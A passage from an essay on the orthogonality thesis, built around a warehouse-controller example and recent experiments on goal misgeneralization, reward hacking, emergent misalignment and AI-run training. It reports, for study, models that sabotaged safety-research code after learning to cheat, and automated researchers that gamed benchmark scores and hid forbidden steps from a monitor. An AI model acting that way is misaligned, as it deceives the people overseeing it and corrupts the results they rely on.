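leaving out smaller terms, where ε is how far each policy may fall short of the best possible one. The number of goals does not appear in the formula. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the reason: once a learner knows accurately enough what its actions do, it can find a reliable policy for any reward.

A learner that only has to prepare for *N* particular goals needs less exploration. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for this case whose exploration requirement grows with *S* · log *N* instead of *S*². Ignoring the other terms, preparing for every goal takes about *S*/log *N* times as much exploration, or roughly 1,400 times as much with 10,000 states and 1,000 goals. This figure shows how quickly the requirement grows, but it doesn't predict how much exploration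 a real learner would need, because the formulas leave out constants and describe the worst case.

These formulas also count every state separately. A hundred shelf spaces that can each be full or empty have 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and no learner could explore them all. Learners in real environments have to rely on similarities between states, so preparing for every goal is feasible only to the extent that those similarities hold for every goal.

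Millidge argues more generally that flexibility reduces efficiency. A fully flexible system must learn and store information that its present goal doesn't require, because some other goal might. It can't use shortcuts that suit only one goal, or turn frequent calculations into habits that would hinder it with other goals. A policy trained only on reward for parcels learns only what affects that reward, and nobody can recover other information from it later. Millidge concludes that complete flexibility is one end of a trade-off, with humans and powerful trained systems somewhere in the middle. He thinks the steepness of this trade-off will help determine whether the future contains a few general systems or a great many specialized ones.

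He connects the trade-off to the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem doesn't show how steep the trade-off is in the actual world. The argument from stored information and lost shortcuts is more convincing because it applies to any system with limited memory and time.

This argument is about one system that can switch goals while it runs. It doesn't count against the strong form on the trained-system view, because an agent whose only goal will ever be shelf space can use every shortcut that helps with shelves. Such an agent even needs fewer resources because it is specialized. The self-retraining agent has a harder task, since it must be flexible about subgoals while its final goal stays fixed. Still, the parcel controller can do without information that would never help with parcels, and it needs flexibility only about gates, vans, shelves and whatever else might get in the way.

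### Whether the extra 2,000 belongs to the goal

Training for shelves costs 2,000 more than training for parcels. According to the strong form, an agent faces no difficulty beyond the goal's own, so it matters whether the extra cost comes from the goal itself or from something else.

There is a good case for counting the extra practice as part of the goal's difficulty. Arbital includes the search for outward actions in that difficulty, and moving boxes around in a simulator to see what frees up space is such a search. There are also more ways to arrange a shelf than to choose a chute for a parcel, so any learner would probably need more practice. Arbital restates the strong form as the claim that an agent that wants a result for its own sake can be at least as good at achieving it as one that is paid for it. If a learner paid for shelf space would also need 3,000 to become competent, then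 wanting shelf space for its own sake doesn't increase the practice required.

But the learner might need the extra practice because of its design. Perhaps the engineers built it for moving belts, with a network that is good at tracking objects and poor at comparing still scenes. They could test this by building a second learner and training each on both goals. If the new learner needs 1,000 for shelves and 3,000 for parcels, the difference comes from how the learners are built. If every design they try needs about three times as much practice for shelves, the shelf goal is probably harder.

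If we define a goal's difficulty as the amount of training the best possible learner would need, we have to either compare only learners with similar starting knowledge or adjust for built-in knowledge, as Chollet's definition of intelligence does. Otherwise, the best learner could be one with a finished shelf policy already in its memory, which would need no training. Every goal would then have zero difficulty, and all training would count against the agent. Either choice requires some judgment about what counts as similar or how much to adjust, so I doubt there is a single correct way to divide the 3,000.

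The answer also affects each view differently. The 2,000 doesn't count on the trained-system view, because an agent that already has the skill is possible. The learner view requires the same learner to serve every goal, so it can't switch to a design that suits shelves. If reducing the training needed for shelves always increases the training needed for parcels, any universal learner will face some difficulty that doesn't come from the goal itself, and the strong form of the learner view will be false by at least that amount. A self-retraining agent for parcels can come with a learner that suits belts, and it needs the extra training only when it needs shelf space as a subgoal.

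Its checks fall on both sides of the line Arbital draws between searching for outward actions and staying committed to a goal. Testing whether a new policy repairs gates is part of the search, while testing whether a retrained planner still aims at sorted parcels is part of staying committed. Arbital treats special trouble in staying committed as evidence against the thesis. If this second test takes about 100 units for every agent, it puts no goal at a disadvantage. If the controller with the 40-gigabyte catalogue has to verify the whole catalogue after each training run, its goal takes more resources to keep, which counts against the strong form.

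### How large a gap the strong form allows

Christiano (2015) began his exchange with Yudkowsky because he was surprised at how confident Arbital's voters were in the thesis. Yudkowsky required 95% efficiency with equivalent resources, a looser standard than Christiano's, which required the efficiency gap to shrink towards zero. But even if the standard were only 50% efficiency, Christiano thought 99% confidence was far too high, though he would then call the thesis "very likely". He also pointed out that the thesis has to hold for goals other than paperclips, and that it seemed much more likely to fail for human values.

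The warehouse figures show how the two standards can come apart. Compare the shelf learner with a rival that learns shelves for 1,000 and has the same running cost. The shelf learner's relative efficiency is

(*n* + 1,000) / (*n* + 3,000)

which is 50% at 1,000 tasks, reaches 95% at 37,000 and is 99.8% at a million. A gap that comes only from training disappears with enough use. If the shelf learner also spent 1.05 per task to the rival's 1, its efficiency would approach 95.2% and never exceed it. It would eventually pass Yudkowsky's test and always fail Christiano's. (Christiano's limit concerns increasing sophistication, not increasing use, and a more sophisticated system might also have more to learn.)

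"Equivalent resources" is ambiguous here too. If it means the computing power each agent has while it runs, the resources used in training don't count, and the shelf learner passes from its first task after training. If it includes all resources used since the agent's creation, the learner fails until its 37,000th task.

Christiano's argument about mid-level behaviour, in his longer reply on Arbital, is a reason to expect a gap in the computing resources needed to run agents with different goals. An agent could be orthogonal in the literal sense if a small part at the top directed enormous internal computations that were mostly independent of its goal. He suggests that this might be impossible because behaviour may have to reflect the goal at some level of organization, since nothing can direct generic behaviour towards a goal that isn't already built into that behaviour.

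In a warehouse controller, a goal such as "sort the parcels" clearly shapes the overall plan, while closing a gripper is much the same whatever the goal. The dispute is about the routines in between, such as dividing the arms among the chutes or choosing which boxes to leave for later. If these routines have to reflect the goal, each must contain or refer to some description of it. Christiano imagines a system that devotes 0.0000001% of its storage and internal communication to its goal. For a controller with 100 gigabytes of storage, that is 100 bytes, about the length of a sentence. With so little storage and communication devoted to it, the goal can guide only fairly large parts of the system.

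Complex goals would then require more resources. If a thousand routines each needed a copy of a one-kilobyte goal, the copies would take up a megabyte, or 0.001% of the storage. A thousand copies of the 40-gigabyte catalogue wouldn't fit, so the routines would have to repeatedly query a central store. An agent could shorten the description of its goal by pointing to the goal indirectly, as in Christiano's example of wanting whatever someone has written in an envelope. But even that pointer may be longer than the simplest goals, and the agent still has to open the envelope.

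Yudkowsky's account of subgoals suggests the opposite, since his paperclip maximiser can lay rails without considering what the titanium is for. Both views could be partly right. Laying rails may be the same task whatever the final goal, while dividing the arms among the chutes depends on that goal. The size of the gap would then depend on how much of an agent's work resembles laying rails. Christiano offers the argument as one plausible way for orthogonality to fail, and he hasn't measured how much efficiency would be lost.

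*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* proposes another ongoing overhead. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that such an agent must keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changes, and must resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that pursue greater intelligence directly would avoid this overhead and tend to outcompete the maximiser. How serious this is depends on how often the agent must translate. Translating once for each new theory adds work that behaves like *T* and matters less the more the agent is used, whereas translating at every decision adds work that behaves like *r* and doesn't.

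Losing to rivals is also weak evidence of inefficiency. A paperclip maximiser might lose because it thinks less efficiently, which would count against the strong form, or because it makes its steel into paperclips while its rivals build computers. One commenter on the essay also noted that competition doesn't always favour intelligence, since ants do very well by being finely adapted to their surroundings.

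In Christiano's model of two competing projects, a project with a 5% handicap has a 48% chance of winning. Productivity varies by a factor of two, which is one standard deviation. If that variation applies to each project independently, the logarithm of the ratio of their productivities has a standard deviation of ln 2 × √2, or 0.98. The handicap shifts that logarithm by ln 0.95, or −0.051, which is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the chance of winning falls only slightly below 50%.

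Christiano adds that the disadvantage grows if the randomness averages out over time. For instance, if the project with the higher average log productivity over 100 independent periods wins, the random variation shrinks by a factor of ten and the handicapped project wins only about 30% of the time. More competitors or less random variation would also make the handicap matter more. Taking his other views into account, he guesses that the total loss might be "tenths of a percent", and he hopes that even slight coordination between the projects would avoid it.

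He preferred the stricter standard anyway, for a practical reason. He wrote that it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. The warehouse is a milder example. Someone who counted only the resources used in running each system would say that the shelf system uses a twentieth as much as the planner, but when all resources are counted over ten tasks, it uses 301 units per task and the planner uses 20.

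## What experiments show when a system is given or trained on a new goal

The warehouse figures depend on three assumptions: every new goal needs its own training run, a system trained on a goal will pursue it, and a controller can learn to repair gates without losing its parcel goal. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly in small simulated worlds and on language models.

### Whether a new goal needs new training

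In *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, Showell argues that narrow training has so far produced only narrow competence. Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines model only the chessboard. Training models to predict language has produced broader abilities than most other objectives have, but Showell notes that these models still do badly at understanding images and acting in physical environments, and that their skills are uneven even within language. Showell counts each such failure as evidence, though usually weak evidence, that a narrow training signal carries too little information to produce general abilities. An enormous amount of computation might overcome this, but Showell is asking what developers could realistically do.

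I find the chess example unpersuasive. A chess engine practises in a world of only a board and pieces, so it could not have learned about anything else, whatever it was rewarded for. A better test would combine a narrow reward with a varied environment. Engineers could reward a controller only for sorted parcels, but train it in a simulator where gates jam, vans break down and customs officials object. To score well, it would have to learn a lot besides sorting.

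The remarks about language models are also out of date, since many current models accept images and some can carry out machine-learning experiments. But developers obtained those abilities by training on much broader material, which fits Showell's view that broad competence needs broad training. If that view is right, the choice of training objective affects how capable the system becomes. This counts against process orthogonality but not against the trained-system reading, which is only about which systems are possible.

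Researchers can also train an agent before anyone chooses its goal. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, did this in three small environments, ignoring the environments' usual rewards. In each training episode, a selection rule picked an observation as the goal, such as a particular square on a grid. The agent was shown the goal and learned from whether it got there. It also learned from its failures, since an agent that set out for square 12 and ended up on square 30 had found one way to reach square 30. After training, a user can name any observation in the environment as the goal.

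In the easiest environment, a grid of 48 squares, the agents learned to reach all 38 reachable squares. They also found the best route to the environment's usual goal slightly sooner than agents trained on its reward. In the second environment, a frozen lake where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, these agents took two to three times as long as the reward-trained agents to reach a similar score, and neither group reached the best possible average. In the third, a car has to build up momentum to climb a steep hill, and neither group succeeded consistently. In both harder environments, success on individual goals rose and fell sharply during training, even while the average over all goals was stable or improving.

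These agents have runtime orthogonality on a small scale, since they can take on a goal that nobody had singled out when training ended. But any observation could serve as a practice goal, so their training covered the whole family of goals that a user could later choose from, and they did not become competent at a kind of goal they had never practised. The family is also limited to goals of reaching a single observation, such as "reach square 30", which excludes goals like "go round the lake twice".

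### Why a policy needs to know its goal

Åström and colleagues had to include the goal in the agent's observations because a policy that isn't told its goal can't serve two goals that demand different actions in the same situation. Suppose a box reaches a junction in the warehouse. To sort parcels the controller has to send it left, and to free shelf space it has to send it right. If the policy sees only the box and the junction, it sends the box left with some fixed probability *p*, so

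success at sorting + success at shelving = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

If a box must go left for sorting and right for shelving, a policy that isn't given the goal can't reliably do both. If it always sends the box left, it always succeeds at sorting and always fails at shelving. If it picks a direction at random, it succeeds half the time at each, and on a task that requires ten such choices in a row, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. Further training can't help, because the policy has no information about which goal applies. A policy that receives the goal *g* as an input, π(*a* | *s*, *g*), can send the box in the correct direction for each goal.

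The limit applies only where the goals conflict. One policy can serve both goals if they require the same action, such as picking up a box that has fallen on the floor. A policy with memory may also be able to work out its goal from what happens, as Branwen's network did when it stopped getting rewards from one lever and switched to the other.

Telling the sorter to free shelf space wouldn't be enough, because it has no input for a goal. Engineers could add one with a small change to the software, but the sorter still wouldn't know how to free shelf space. That skill has to come from training or from a planner.

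Language models receive goals as written instructions, and the best ones already have a wide range of skills to apply to them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, ten research assignments. Each was to reduce one kind of bad behaviour in a smaller model, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. The code Opus 4.8 wrote needed approval from a monitor, which was also Opus 4.8 but had instructions to look for rule violations and reject any code that contained them. Each attempt began in a fresh session with a file of notes from earlier attempts, so the assignments differed in the instructions and notes the model received.

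The paper wasn't designed to study how models take on goals, and its assignments all belong to one field, but it does show that a single trained system can be useful for many subgoals without separate training for each. This helps the trained-system view with its most awkward requirement, that an intelligent agent should have broad skills. A self-retraining agent built on such a model would also need to retrain less often than the warehouse controller. The paper is weaker evidence about final goals. If a model follows whatever instructions it is given, its assignment looks like a subgoal of following instructions, much as sorting parcels is a subgoal for AIXI when parcels earn the reward.

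### Whether a system trained on a goal pursues it

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was consistent across ten random seeds.

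In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In one coin-collecting game, running to the right earned exactly as many points during training as getting the coin, so the reward did not favor either goal.

To find out more precisely what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it wasn't aiming for the wall either. Training also produced a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and seeing a coin made no significant difference to them. One training run on one objective had therefore produced two networks that tracked different things, and neither tracked the coin.

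Another of their experiments is closer to the parcel controller's situation. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to treat a subgoal as worth pursuing for its own sake.

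Langosco and colleagues also propose a test for whether a system is pursuing a goal at all. It compares how probable the system's behaviour would be if it were aiming at something with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no aim. In a small grid world, where they could calculate both probabilities, a path that led competently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a system with an aim, while a path that got stuck had a probability of 0.0674. Like Armstrong's ice-cream test, this tests behaviour, and they don't claim that their agents search internally for ways to achieve a goal.

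When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were far more likely to go for the coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues examined how much of this variety is enough. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner gets about 99% of the available reward, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change. In two of their three environments, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

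Their alternative selects training levels by regret:

regret on a level = best possible reward − reward the policy gets

The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it isn't. A program that looks for high-regret levels will therefore keep returning to the rare ones where the two goals differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret can't fail badly in this way on any mix of the available levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods they tried produced cheese-seeking mice when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The practical methods fall short of the theorem's guarantee because they have to estimate the best possible reward and may never encounter the levels where the goals differ. In the environment with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training.

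These results are mixed for the learner view. They show that *L*(*g*) may be skilled without having *g* as its goal, even when the reward is correct on every training example. But the outcome also depends on the learner and the range of its experience, so a better learner could come closer to giving each system the goal it was trained on. The results don't affect the trained-system view, because agents that go for the coin are possible. Langosco and colleagues produced some by varying the coin's position.

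Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) found the same failure in language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used rewards to train models on a set where the correct answer was always option A. A model could earn full reward by doing the maths or by always choosing A. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. Without the biased training, it got 82% right and chose A 26% of the time.

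Some models still worked out the correct number in their written reasoning but then selected A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a grader model flagged this in 66% of cases after biased training, compared with 6% after unbiased training. A stricter check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, put the rates at 19% and 0%. The two methods give very different rates, but both show a large increase. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not take the shortcut, but the similarly sized Llama 3.1-8B did, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

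The maze experiments don't show whether an agent that ignores the coin could find it if it tried. A maths model's reasoning trace can show whether the model is able to find the right answer, because the correct number is written there. This is good evidence for treating competence and goals as separate properties of a trained system, as the trained-system view has to do. It doesn't show that the model wants to choose A, since a simple habit at the end of its reasoning would produce the same answers.

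### What further training does to other goals

An agent that retrains itself also has to keep its final goal while it learns. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built a model in which training on one task destroys performance on another (*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, 2026). They first trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to respond in one of two ways, which they named Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels. At this stage the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

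The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to zero, because training had made the model always answer as Alice, who refuses questions with label B. When they trained on label B instead, the model answered as Bob and refused questions with label A.

A simplified model explains why. Let *wᵢ* be the share of answers given in style *i*, *rᵢ* the average reward that style earns on the training questions, and *R* the average reward over all styles. If training can change only the shares, it pushes style *i* up or down in proportion to

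*wᵢ* · (*rᵢ* − *R*)

If Alice always earns 1 on the A questions, Bob always earns 0, and each has a share of one half, then *R* is 0.5. The push is +0.25 for Alice and −0.25 for Bob. The formula doesn't include performance on the B questions, so nothing prevents that performance from collapsing. Barzdukas and colleagues designed the model to fail in this way, so it shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. If the parcel controller retrained its planner and rewarded only gate repairs, a fall in its performance on parcels would likewise not affect the reward, so it would have to test for that separately.

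In the multiple-choice experiment, the side effect was unintended. Mishra and colleagues gave their models 50 exam questions on subjects such as biology and formal logic, which had not been part of the biased training. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77% of them, compared with 27% after unbiased training. They also asked this model a single question 50 times, giving it a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B, which showed that it favoured the letter rather than the harm. Further training with the correct answers in random positions reduced the bias in some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions afterwards.

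Betley and colleagues described a broader change in behaviour, called emergent misalignment, in a 2025 preprint, *Emergent Misalignment*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. These answers did not appear in a control experiment that used equally insecure code but had the user request it for a computer-security class.

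MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a similar effect in a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reward on tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people and to help with harmful requests. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but it behaved harmfully elsewhere much less often.

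In both studies, the effect on other behaviour depended not only on the rewarded action but also on what it implied about the assistant. Writing insecure code for a class suggests a helpful assistant, whereas hiding the insecurity from a user suggests a malicious one. A language model has learned about both kinds of character from human text, but a small network that learns gate repair from scratch has not, so it's unclear how much of this would carry over to the warehouse. The results are directly relevant to an agent that retrains its own language model, because changing one skill may also change how it treats people.

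Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier goals survive later training. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and the other 96 had a second stage, usually with a different object. The researchers then had the agents choose between two objects in 276 pairings. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used some of the pairings to estimate a score for each object. In about 90% of the remaining pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

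After the second stage, the agents still valued what they had learned to value in the first, even when the second stage never rewarded it. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises that sum only until it reaches a fixed target.

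In a simplified version, the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent that first trains on red crosses gives red and cross a value of 1 each. When it then trains on red rings, a red ring already has a value of 1 because it is red, so red and ring each gain half of the missing 1. Red rises to 1.5, ring rises to 0.5, and cross stays at 1. A red cross is now worth 2.5 and a red ring only 2, so the agent prefers the object from its earlier training. If it had trained only on red rings, red and ring would each have had a value of 1, and it would have preferred the ring.

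The full model, which also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, predicted the agents' choices better than several alternatives. But a version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well, so order seems to have a fairly small effect overall. Brown and Young used one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

The persistence of the first goal partly supports the self-retraining view, since it shows that a second round of training need not erase that goal. But the agents also came to value the object in the second round, and nothing in the set-up made that value depend on the earlier goal. A controller that learned about gates in the same network might keep valuing parcels but also start to value working gates for their own sake. That would be a problem whenever leaving a gate broken was best for the parcels.

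### Whether AI systems can run the training

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether an AI system can direct a training run. People chose ten kinds of bad behaviour and, for each, a small open model to correct. They also chose the benchmarks, the standard tests used to score the results. Copies of Opus 4.8 then worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours. Each copy read about existing methods, proposed one of its own, and wrote the code and training data for it. It could train the small model for about 30 minutes before a separate program scored the result.

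On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

For example, if training raised a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7, the method closed half the gap. The system then combined the results from each benchmark by taking their geometric mean. Results of 0.64 and 0.25 give an overall score of 0.4, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

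For all ten behaviours, the leading method improved the smaller model on a further benchmark that the AI researchers never saw. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers worked on seven of the behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of research ability, because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, whereas the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

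Here, Opus 4.8 was training smaller models. In 74% of the methods, the smaller model generated some of its own training data. For instance, to make models less likely to agree with mistaken users, almost every method had the model produce better answers and then trained it on them. But the smaller model wasn't directing its own training, because it didn't decide to do this or judge whether it had worked.

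Another experiment came closer to an AI system improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by the measure Chen and colleagues used. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the behaviours Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. People again chose the objective, and this time they also fixed the training method.

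None of these systems passes the three tests for self-retraining. People set up the research that led to each training run and supplied the objective. They also set the training budget, so Opus 4.8 never had to decide whether half an hour of computing time would be better used for something else. The experiments do show that current systems can do much of the work a self-retraining agent would need to do, such as choosing a training method, making the data and learning from failed attempts. How well they did this also depended on the software around them, including a forum where the copies shared results.

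Checking the results was harder to delegate to the AI systems. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, a copy resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which sometimes worked. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. These attempts resemble the policy that holds a magnet to the gate sensor, except that here the AI system directing the training was gaming the measurement.

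Chen and colleagues chose problems for which good benchmarks already exist. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research lacks such benchmarks and includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and that the results may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. People could then be confident they had aligned a new system when they had not. Checking whether a retrained planner still aims at sorted parcels looks like one of these hard-to-supervise tasks.

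## Whether learning and acting can be separated in present systems

The three views of the orthogonality thesis all assume that a learning process can be distinguished from what it produces. This was easy in the retraining experiments because each training run had a beginning and an end. It is harder with systems that keep changing while people use them. There is also a mathematical argument that any learner, however much it changes, is equivalent to a single fixed rule.

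### Any learner as one fixed rule

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abel, Precup and colleagues define an agent much as Legg and Hutter do, as a function from histories to the probabilities of the next action. They see "no real distinction between an agent and a policy".

Any learner fits this definition. Suppose it starts with weights *w*₀ (the parameters of its network) and acts on a policy π that depends on its current weights. After each action *a* and observation *o*, it changes its weights by an update rule *U*. If *w*(*h*) stands for its weights after history *h*, then

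*w*(*h* followed by *a*, *o*) = *U*(*w*(*h*), *a*, *o*)

Starting from *w*₀ and applying this step by step gives the weights after any history. The learner's behaviour is therefore

λ(*h*) = the action probabilities that π gives for *h* with weights *w*(*h*)

The rule λ stays the same for as long as the learner runs. The weights change only because the history gets longer, much as the value of 3*x* changes with *x* while the formula stays the same. The history also includes any random numbers the learner uses and any practice it does in a simulator.

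Whether an agent counts as still learning can depend on how one describes it. Abel, Precup and colleagues prove that one can describe any agent as switching between the members of some set of other agents, and that there are infinitely many such sets. Suppose a controller normally sends boxes to the left, but sends them to the right after a jam. If the set contains only "always left" and "always right", the controller keeps switching for as long as jams keep happening, so it counts as never having stopped learning. If the set includes the complete rule "to the left normally, to the right after a jam", the controller has followed that rule from the start and counts as having learned nothing since.

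*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides an agent into a summary of its history, a set of policies that act on the summary, and a learning rule that picks a policy. Designers can shift work between these parts. For example, if the summary includes everything the agent has learned, a single policy may be enough.

Once practice counts as part of the history, a universal learner is one fixed rule that becomes competent at whatever goal it practises. The learner reading, ∃*L* ∀*g* C(*L*(*g*), *g*), is therefore closer in strength than it first looked to the claim that a single trained system can pursue any goal, ∃π ∀*g* C(π, *g*). The two then differ mainly in whether the system must be competent from the start or may practise first.

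### The warehouse controller, twice

Suppose a supplier starts using blue labels, and the warehouse controller has no information about which chute these parcels belong in. After each parcel, a scanner reports the correct chute.

One version of the controller changes its weights. It stores an estimate, *w*, of the probability that a blue parcel belongs on the left. The estimate starts at 0.5, and after each parcel the controller moves it halfway towards the result, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. If the first three parcels belong left, left and right, *w* goes to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.4375. Since *w* is now below 0.5, the controller sends the next parcel right.

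The other version has fixed weights and a growing memory. It writes every result in a log, and when a blue parcel arrives, it calculates its estimate from the whole log:

(0.125 × 0.5) + (0.125 × 1) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.4375

It also sends the next parcel to the right. After any series of parcels, the two versions will send the next one the same way, so someone who watched only the chutes could never tell them apart.

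The two controllers do behave differently when engineers copy or freeze their weights. If the engineers copy only the weights to a new machine, the updating controller keeps what it learned about blue labels and the logging controller loses it. If they switch off all weight updates, the updating controller stops learning and the logging controller continues to learn. So anyone who thinks the agent is the trained system has to decide whether the log is part of that system. If it isn't, what the logging controller learned about blue labels is stored outside the agent. If it is, a trained system can keep learning after its training has ended.

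### Speed, cost and control

The logging controller needs more computation than the updating controller. Over 10,000 blue parcels, the updating controller makes 10,000 small calculations, while the logging controller rereads its whole log for each parcel, about 50 million entries in total. It could avoid this by saving its latest estimate, but then it would be an updating controller that keeps its weight in a file.

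A table with a stored answer for every history would need far more storage than a learner. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) describes a system that must find a target on a grid. To store the best path to every possible target on an empty 6-by-6 grid, the system needs 35 paths. If any square might contain a wall, there are 2³⁶ layouts, or about 69 billion, and it needs a set of paths for each. A learner needs to remember only what it discovers in the layout it is in. The fixed-rule argument shows that two systems can behave identically, but it doesn't account for the resources they use, so it can't settle anything about the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about efficiency.

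Whether a system is still learning is also more than a matter of description, because designers have limited resources. Abel, Precup and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the chosen set of agents, but point out that designers can't choose that set freely. They need a network they have the resources to run and an update rule that works at a reasonable speed. In one experiment, the environment switched at random between ten versions, with a 0.1% chance of a switch at each step. A learner that always made updates of the same size earned more reward than one whose updates shrank to zero, because no single policy available to either learner was best in all ten versions.

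It also matters who controls the change. In the derivation, the update rule *U* uses only the controller's own history. If the engineers retrain the controller on data from 499 other warehouses, the new weights depend on events the controller never observed, and no rule based on its own history could predict them. One could add "received new weights" to the history as an observation, but that describes the retraining as an outside event that happened to the controller. To treat the retraining as the agent's own learning, one has to include the engineers and the other warehouses in the agent.

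Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish between a system that people retrain whenever its performance drops too far and one that determines for itself when and how to update. They grant that both are legitimate ways of learning and differ only in what triggers an update. On the self-retraining view, that difference is essential, and the fixed-rule argument doesn't remove it.

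### Learning within a prompt and from notes

Large language models are a real example of a system with fixed weights and a growing memory. If a prompt contains a few examples of an unfamiliar pattern, a model can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Branwen's lever-pulling network learned with frozen parameters in much the same way.

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show that this kind of learning is exactly equivalent to a change in weights. They study a block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In the block, an attention layer combines the question with the rest of the prompt, and a second network then processes the result. They prove that if the examples were removed from the prompt, a slight change to the second network's weights would make the block give the same output.

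A version with single numbers shows why. Suppose the second network multiplies its input by 2. The question alone gives it an input of 3, so the output is 6. With the examples in the prompt, the input becomes 4 and the output 8. A weight of 8/3 would have produced 8 from the question alone. In a full-sized block, the weights form a matrix *W*, the question alone gives an input vector *x*, and the examples add a vector *d*. Then

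*W*(*x* + *d*) = (*W* + Δ*W*)*x*, where Δ*W* = (*Wd*)*x*ᵀ / (*x*ᵀ*x*)

Δ*W* is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which is a very simple kind of change to a matrix. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic transformer blocks.

The equivalence is limited because the change in weights depends on the question. If another question gives an input of 1 without the examples and 3 with them, the output is 6, and the equivalent weight is 6 instead of 8/3. So in this construction, a single retrained network does not replace the prompted model for every question. The result also doesn't show that a system can learn as much from a prompt as from a training run. Behdin and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a prompt of limited length lets a system explore well and work out which of its past actions led to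 a reward.

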